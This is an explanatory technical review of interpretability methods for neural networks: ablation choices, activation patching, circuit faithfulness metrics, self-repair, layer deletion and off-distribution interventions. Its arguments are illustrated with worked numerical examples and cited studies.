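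Zero ablation changes the totals to 2 and −2. The network now answers "no" every time, and its accuracy drops to 50% if the two answers are equally common. Mean ablation sets c to 5, which gives totals of 7 and 3 and causes no errors. The results differ because the network needs c to be near 5 but needs no information from the component. A researcher who ran only the zero ablation might wrongly conclude that the component helps decide the answer.

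Mean ablation can mislead in the same way. If the rule is instead x + |c| > 5, and the component's output c is +5 or −5 at random, the average of c is 0, a value the component never produces. Mean ablation therefore breaks the network, even though the sign of c carries no information. Copying the component's value from another input doesn't change the network's output, because that value is also +5 or −5.

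| Replacement | Question it asks |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the network need any output here, even a constant one? |
| Average over many inputs | Does it need the part of the output that varies across those inputs? |
| Value from a random other input (resampling) | Does it need the value for this input, or will another natural value do? |
| Value from a closely matched input | Does it need the information that differs between the two inputs? |
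| Best constant | How well could the network do without information from this component? |

Much of this literature uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 Small to a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. The circuit contains 26 attention heads.

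If every prompt in the set calls for a name, a component's average output still carries the information that a name comes next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) therefore suggests zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for finding one that only determines which name.

### Lost information and misleading information

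Replacing a component's output can do damage because it deletes what the output conveyed about the input and may also insert false or contradictory information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that gives the lowest average loss. In the first example above, any constant between 3 and 7 would leave accuracy at 100%.

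No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses for the values it can take, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from the choice of replacement.

Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablating a component comes from the value that replaces it, using GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement value.

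The choice of replacement also affected how good known circuits looked. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside the hand-built IOI circuit with fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one. With the other replacements, a search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower.

Optimal ablation fits its constant to make the damaged network perform well, so it shows what the network could do without the component's information, which may differ from what the network normally does. For example, the constant might switch on a part of the network that is usually inactive. Li and Janson also note that some spoofing can remain, because every available value may convey something to later layers.

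### Copying values between prompts

Activation patching, which the causal abstraction experiments used to test a proposed algorithm, can also locate information. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the same MLP's output with the saved value, and records how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model carries information about the landmark.

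The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate information about language instead. Two prompts about the leaders of different countries would reveal components that distinguish the leaders, but not a component that detects that the answer should be a country, because its output is the same for both prompts.

In a programming task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text. Mean ablation, which averaged over different names, gave more complete circuits. Good scores were also easier to get with patching, so they are weaker evidence that a circuit is complete.

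### Necessary and sufficient

A researcher can patch a value from a corrupted prompt into a working run and see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The reverse, which they call denoising, patches a value from the working run into the corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither method has to involve random noise.

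They use logic gates to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the working run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is either A AND B or A OR B.

| Output | Corrupting A in the working run | Restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the output breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, so the output stays broken |
| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so the output survives | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the output recovers |

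Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only restores values, one at a time, will miss both inputs. Only corrupting values one at a time will miss both inputs to an OR gate, because either input is sufficient without the other. In transformers, an attention head that relies on an earlier head can produce the AND pattern, while redundant heads can produce the OR pattern. Self-repair, in which later components make up for part of an ablation, can also make a component look less important than it is.

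A test of sufficiency can miss components that helped produce the answer. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone repairs the answer, because the saved value was computed using the information the head copied. The experiment finds a point through which all the relevant information passes, but it doesn't identify the head.

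These patterns don't show that the network contains discrete gates, because adding contributions and applying a threshold can produce the same results. If A and B each add 1 to a sum, and the network outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.5, the results match an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, they match an OR gate. The contributions could come from two soft heuristics.

### Noise or another word?

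The method of corrupting a prompt affects which components a patching experiment identifies. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common methods. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum".

Earlier work with Gaussian noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts by restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but a much weaker one with word replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

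The two methods also identified different attention heads on the IOI task. When the researchers measured the probability of the right name, word replacement identified three of the four "S-Inhibition" heads, which help later heads ignore the repeated name, but neither of the two heads that detect the repetition. Gaussian noise identified two of the S-Inhibition heads and one of the heads that detect the repetition.

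Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into off-distribution states. The IOI circuit ends in "Name Mover" heads, which copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise, they gave the two names similar weights, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the normal logit difference between the names, compared with 104% after word replacement. This suggests that noise damages other parts of the mechanism as well as removing information about the name. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate localisation.

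### Effects that depend on other components

The gap between the two directions of patching can itself be informative. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define a component's interaction effect as

interaction = drop from corrupting it in the working run − gain from restoring it in the corrupted run

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is +1 for an input to the AND gate, −1 for an input to the OR gate and 0 if the output is A + B.

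Restoring a component and corrupting it can give very different estimates of its importance. Restoring one Name Mover head in GPT-2 Small raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in a working run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone had almost no effect because the heads that use their output were still receiving corrupted information.

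The effect of corrupting a group of heads can be even harder to predict. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, their net effect is to favour the wrong name, and corrupting them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

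Interaction does not reliably distinguish an algorithm from heuristics whose contributions add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied transformers compiled with Tracr, which turns exact, human-written programs into transformer weights. All of the compiled programs follow algorithms, but in 99 of 129, no component had a measurable interaction on any pair of inputs.

The size of the interaction also changes with the prompts, even when the network's weights stay the same. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions of patching gave rankings of the heads that had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted IOI prompts swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when they used three unrelated names.

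Some interactions are invisible if researchers patch only one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this for simplified networks. A small example shows why. Let component B compute b = 2a from the output of component A, with normal values of a = 1 and b = 2. Two rival rules for the network's output are

y = a + b

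y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

Changing a to 0 makes B recompute b as 0, and both rules then give 0. Changing b to 0 while leaving a at 1 gives 1 under both rules. No experiment on one component can detect the extra term, because it is zero whenever a has its normal value or B computes b from a. Setting a to 0 while holding b at 2 separates the rules, because the first then gives 2 and the second gives 0.

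Real networks are less tidy, so single patches usually give some evidence. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. In 171, the mean square of an interaction of this form was more than ten times as large when both outputs changed together.

A single measurement can still be reliable in some cases. For one connection in the IOI circuit, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a fixed change to a Name Mover head by a median of only 2.62% of that effect's typical size. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

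### How well does a circuit account for the behaviour?

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The original indirect object identification (IOI) study reported that its circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues found that this score depends heavily on the details of the test.

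The original test used mean ablation on whole components at specific token positions. Resampling and ablating at every position each gave lower scores. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablations were at specific positions.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit preserves depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

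These disagreements arise even in a model built to run a known program. Miller and colleagues also studied a Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's in a text so far. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Three automatic methods based on resampling failed to recover the "true" circuit defined by zero ablation, but after some adjustments, all three perfectly recovered the one defined by resampling.

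More recent models are also sensitive to the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from a corrupted prompt, then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a task about completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The method doesn't always matter. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), zero, mean and input-specific ablation of the same heads each made a model that had been adding one too many return to ordinary addition every time.

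The test should also match the proposed circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a test that keeps only the connections in a circuit with one that keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, because it restored many connections that the circuit excludes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but this may not mean that the models use a separate heuristic for each kind of token. Connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and repeating the search on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most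 of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance.

To check that its method could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to use memorised answers after another. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Different lists of connections are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the researcher also tests each circuit on the other's inputs.

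### From location to kind of computation

A task can depend on a component that does nothing specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of other components with the same size and mix of types, so by this standard the circuits were necessary.

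But ablating a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits overlapped heavily, largely because they shared many MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred across examples. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain this result.

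Even a specific effect may be consistent with several kinds of computation. Two networks that add hours on a 12-hour clock could both use an attention head to bring the second number to the position where the answer appears. One network might then add by rotating an angle, and the other by looking up the sum in a table. Ablating the head would break both networks, so the result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two mechanisms. The ablation would show where each network needs the second number, but not how it computes the sum.

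Ablation can help distinguish the mechanisms if they would produce different patterns of errors. If the table uses one neuron for each of the 144 ordered sums, removing a neuron should break a single sum, such as 9 + 5, and leave the other 143 unchanged. In a rotation network where every neuron contributes to the logits on every sum, removing one should slightly change the logits on nearly all of them. Removing a neuron from a table that spread each entry over many neurons would not be expected to break just one sum, so the researcher has to specify how the table stores its entries before running the test.

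## Does gradual decline under damage point to heuristics?

A network's accuracy may fall slowly as researchers ablate more and more of it, which is usually called graceful degradation. This pattern can suggest that the network uses heuristics, but it doesn't prove it, because both heuristics and exact procedures can fail either slowly or suddenly. The pattern suggests heuristics because removing one rule from a bag of them should lower accuracy only a little, since the other rules still contribute, whereas the steps of an algorithm depend on one another, so removing one should ruin the answer.

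### Sudden and slow failure

Suppose ten heuristics each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 6.5. Removing three heuristics lowers the right answer's logit to 7, so it remains the top answer. Removing a fourth lowers it to 6, and the wrong answer becomes the top answer. Someone who recorded only the top answer would see no effect from the first three removals and complete failure at the fourth, as if the fourth heuristic were an essential step.

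The wrong answer's logit usually differs between prompts. Suppose it is 0.5 for a tenth of the prompts, 1.5 for another tenth, and so on up to 9.5. Each removal then makes one more tenth of the prompts fail.

| Heuristics removed | Logit of the right answer | Top answer when the rival is at 6.5 | Chance of sampling the right answer over that rival at T = 1 | Accuracy over all the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
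| 0 | 10 | Right | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | Right | 92% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | Right | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | Right | 62% | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | Wrong | 38% | 60% |

Accuracy over all the prompts falls in a straight line as damage increases, although each prompt goes from right to wrong in one step. The slope comes from the spread of margins across prompts. An exact procedure would produce the same line if each of its parts added 1 to the margin, and the neurons of a network that adds by rotating angles might do this.

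Spare copies can also make an exact procedure fail gradually. Suppose a network contains five copies of a circuit that adds correctly, a damaged copy outputs nothing, and one working copy is enough. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of being damaged, the network still works with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. That probability falls to 67% when the chance of damage is 80%, and to 41% when it is 90%, so average accuracy declines gradually even though each damaged copy fails completely.

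The logit difference on individual prompts distinguishes these two cases. It falls by 1 with each removal in the voting network but stays constant in the network with spare copies until the last copy fails.

### Memorising networks break sooner

Experiments on image classifiers found nearly the opposite of what the inference predicts. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) shuffled some of the training labels. No pattern links an image to a random label, so a network has to memorise those images one by one. The team then set more and more randomly chosen units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images.

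Networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner as units were removed than networks trained on true ones. This held for a small network that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer network and a 50-layer one. Adding noise in proportion to each unit's normal variation gave the same result in the two smaller networks. A network that memorises is close to a lookup table, the most piecemeal kind of computation, yet these networks were more fragile. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something important.

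The pattern also appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and accuracy on new images was 0.91.

These results distinguish rules that cover many images from entries that cover one, but not an algorithm from heuristics, because nobody knows an exact procedure for recognising images and the networks that generalised may well have used broad heuristics.

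Training methods also change the ablation curve. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the ablated fraction exceeded the fraction used in training. After that, accuracy fell much faster in the memorising networks. Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorising network can withstand dropout by copying its information to just enough other units. A flat start to an ablation curve may therefore reflect how a network was trained rather than what it computes.

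The same experiments are a reason to be cautious about units that look like heuristics. Some units responded mainly to one class of image, as a rule for recognising that class would. Ablating them did no more damage than ablating less selective units, and in the 11-layer networks, ablating the most selective units tended to do less damage.

### Deleting whole layers

Removing an entire layer is a harsher test. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed layers from two kinds of image classifier. In VGG, a 15-layer network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running sum, as transformer layers do.

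Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. Deleting more blocks raised the error rate smoothly, to only about 20% after ten deletions. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised it smoothly.

Veit and colleagues explain this by listing the routes through the network. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, and an input x, the output is

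x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Information can pass through or around each block, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Deleting ten blocks from a 54-block network leaves about one path in a thousand, which is still 2⁴⁴ paths. The paper concludes that the network behaves like an ensemble, many shallow networks whose answers are combined.

The path count depends only on the wiring, so it isn't evidence for this conclusion. Any network with 54 such blocks, including one that runs an exact algorithm, loses half its remaining paths with each deletion. The count also can't explain why some blocks matter more than others. Deleting a layer from VGG gives the next layer an input in a format it has never received, so the resulting collapse doesn't show that VGG follows an algorithm.

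Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer another explanation of the same results. They propose that a group of neighbouring blocks works on one representation, with the first block making a rough estimate and the later ones improving it. On this account, deleting a block makes the estimate slightly less accurate, but the next block can still use it.

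An ancient method for finding square roots behaves in exactly this way. To find the square root of 2, start with x = 1 and repeat the step

x → x + (2/x − x)/2

Five steps of Newton's method give the square root of 2 to eleven decimal places, 1.41421356237. Deleting any one step changes none of those digits. Deleting two gives 1.414216, deleting three gives 1.417, and deleting four gives 1.5. Shuffling the steps has no effect because they are all identical. This is a general procedure that works for every positive number, and it passes all the tests that suggested an ensemble.

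Greff and colleagues tested their account on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. If blocks refine one estimate, their errors should average about zero and become less spread out in later blocks. This held in three of the network's four stages, but blocks in the last stage tended to underestimate. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if a stage's final output serves as the true value, any sum of unrelated terms also gets closer to its final value as fewer terms remain to be added.

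### How language models use their depth

Language models show similar robustness. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues suggest that the later half of a model works partly as an ensemble, in which the contributions of many components combine to predict the next token.

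Accuracy on ordinary text is an average over many easy predictions, and performance on harder tasks declines differently. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed about as good, but removing certain layers sharply reduced scores on mathematics and programming problems.

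Long answers give errors more chances to accumulate, so the team also tested arithmetic on its own. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing some of the middle layers still caused large drops. When they removed layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B, the programs it wrote had many more unbalanced parentheses.

Deleting the same layer can therefore look like graceful degradation on one task and like a broken step in an algorithm on another. But a sharp drop in arithmetic performance doesn't show that the model adds by an exact algorithm, since the deleted layer might have held many of its arithmetic heuristics.

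In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B at the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much the computations at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a clear effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. The second-half layers did matter for predicting the current token, so they seem to adjust that prediction and produce little that later tokens use. The team also found no sign that harder mathematics problems or questions with more reasoning steps used more of the model's depth. Most of the main measurements used only ten problems.

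Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar process of guessing and refining. The top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, set out to tell refinement and averaging apart. They compare three accounts of depth:

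- Layers build on one another's results, each producing more abstract features than the last.
- Layers take small steps along a smooth path, and a deeper model takes finer steps.
- Layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when added.

Under the averaging account, the network averages ℓ estimates with independent errors, so its error variance is 1/ℓ that of one estimate. Deleting one layer of 32 raises the variance by only 3%, which would explain the robustness. If the loss grows in proportion to this variance, the part of the loss that depends on depth should also fall as 1/ℓ. In data from the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues found that it fell as ℓ^(−1.2 ± 0.3).

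This doesn't rule out smooth refinement, because small networks trained to imitate a smooth process also had an exponent near 1 early in training, though it rose to about 3 with more training. The researchers favour averaging partly because successive updates in Pythia models were barely correlated, whereas steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions. They call the result "inefficient yet robust". It describes most layers on most tokens, so a few layers could still follow an exact procedure on a few tokens without affecting the average.

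Layers also don't always contribute independently. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and Pythia was not tested. Interventions showed that a layer corrects more when the layer before it contributes more. Deleting a layer therefore also removes some of the correction that would have followed, even if nothing in the network responds to damage itself.

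### Self-repair

This compensation makes ablation a poor measure of how much a component normally contributes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured the compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts. They first calculated how much each attention layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top token. Then they replaced that output with its value from another prompt and recorded how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

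For layers near the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Compensation also came from the late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit but lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to do this.

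Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers of several models led to self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

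Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final stream vector shorter, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after the ablation,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no later component compensates for the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

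Much of the rest comes from a few neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution on the tokens where that head mattered most.

Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general explanation, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads might be able to make the same refinement. The earliest one normally makes it and adds a signal that it has been made, and without that signal a later head makes it instead. One head in GPT-2 Medium fits this idea, because adding its own output to its input made it contribute less. But heads that copy information from the previous token don't seem to have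 backups, so the explanation can't cover every component.

If a backup head contributes only when the main head is missing, removing either one alone may change nothing, as with the inputs to an OR gate. A researcher can expose the main head's role by holding all later components at their original values during the ablation, or by removing both heads. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation.

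None of these causes is specific to heuristics. Normalisation acts the same way whatever the layers compute, and an exact program can include a backup rule that does a job only if no earlier step has done it.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. Early home computers used it, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. The processor is digital and deterministic. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out by changing a few stored numbers, and moves to the next.

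An earlier project had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

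Jonas and Kording call that interpretation "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game. For example, if only one of three games used a certain instruction to start up, every transistor needed only for that instruction would seem specific to that game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one calculation.

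The results are also evidence against inferring heuristics from robustness. This digital machine passed the test after 45% of single removals. The test was coarse, though, because a game that started could still go wrong later.

Averaging over many damaged chips would also make a chip's failures look gradual, even though each chip either starts a given game or doesn't. Suppose a researcher removes transistors at random, and one removal can't undo the harm of another. The chance that the game still starts is then at most 56% after one removal, 31% after two, 17% after three and 5% after five.

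Testing many related tasks reduces the risk of finding the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used 46 tasks in six models, ablating the neurons that mattered most for one task and testing all the others. Ablating neurons chosen for a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on non-language tasks by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. These neurons clearly serve more than one test, but they could implement either exact grammatical rules or a large set of soft preferences.

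### Weight noise and aphasia

The kinds of errors a damaged network makes can be more informative than how fast its accuracy falls. Psychologists have long compared the errors of damaged networks with those of people who have brain injuries. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice damaged small networks to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of LLaVA 1.6 with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language ability, after a stroke. LLaVA 1.6 reads images and text, and its language part has 13 billion parameters. The model and the patients both had to name 175 pictures from a standard clinical test.

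The team damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time, by choosing between 10% and 100% of its units and changing each of their weights w to

w′ = w · (1 + noise)

The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. Even at the lowest noise level, about 18% of the altered weights changed sign. Across all settings and 50 random repeats, the experiment included about 37 million picture-naming trials.

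The model's output probabilities spread out smoothly as the damage increased. This is weak evidence of graded computation inside the network, because output probabilities can change smoothly even when some internal states are discrete, and averaging over repeats smooths out abrupt changes.

The comparison with patients is more specific. For each type of response, the team ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that response, ranked them again by how often the damaged model gave it, and then correlated the two rankings.

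| Response to a picture of a cat, for example | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|
| The correct name | 0.50 |
| A word related in meaning, such as "dog" | 0.32 |
| A word related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| An unrelated word | 0.44 |
| A non-word that sounds like the target | 0.35 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| A word that only sounds similar, such as "mat" | 0.11 |
| An invented word unlike the target | 0.08 |

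The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The team had predicted this because the model produces pieces of written text and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Predicting which errors should match and which should not is a stronger test than looking for a smooth curve.

The model differed from the patients in other ways. When missing responses were excluded, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched the model's. On difficult pictures, patients often produced a partly correct word, while the model tended to give no answer or meaningless text. Changes in the best-fitting noise level also didn't significantly track patients' recovery over time.

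The evidence on severity is unclear. The paper states that no level of noise reproduced severe patients' errors well. But it also reports a correlation of −0.75 between the quality of the match and a clinical score. Higher scores mean milder aphasia, so this correlation would imply that mild patients were harder to match.

Two systems' errors can match significantly even when their causes differ. The patients and the model tended to produce non-words for the same pictures, but Yang and colleagues attribute the patients' non-words to trouble assembling sounds and the model's to trouble choosing a word. They say the errors match because the same pictures are hard for both.

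## Can an intervention give the right answer by the wrong route?

A researcher may copy an internal value from one run into another and find that the output changes as predicted. To conclude from this that the network uses the value as hypothesized, the researcher must assume that the altered network still reaches its answer by its usual mechanism. But an intervention can combine values that never occur together on real inputs, and in this off-distribution state, parts of the network that are normally inactive may produce the predicted answer.

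### How a swap leaves the natural range

Grant and colleagues prove that even a very simple swap can do this. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). Two of these states, (r, 0) and (0, r), lie on the edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives the state (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

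The new state is outside the disc, although each of its two values is within that neuron's normal range. The proof extends to any convex region (one without dents or holes) except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. In such a box, each neuron can take any value in its range regardless of the other neurons' values, so every combination is natural.

The proof shows that some swaps must produce states outside the region, but many may stay inside it. Swapping values between any two states within 0.7r of the disc's centre keeps both inside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping values within a learned subspace. All three produced sets of states that differed measurably from the natural ones.

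### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving a network's state outside its natural range is harmless if it doesn't affect anything the researcher is making a claim about. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, adding (1, −1) to the state (3, 2) doesn't change that layer's response, even if the network never reaches (4, 1) by itself. The directions that a matrix maps to zero, such as (1, −1) here, form its null space.

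Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim, for instance by producing the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate. In their example, a network with three ReLU units assigns an input to class A if the units' values add up to more than zero. There are two natural inputs from class A and two from class B. The intervention adds the average difference between the A states and the B states to each B state, which should turn B into A.

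| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, input 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, input 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, input 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs switch to A, so the intervention gets a perfect score. Input 2 switches because of unit 1, which also responds to a natural A input. Input 1 switches only because of unit 3. That unit is zero on all four natural inputs, so input 1's switch gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises an A.

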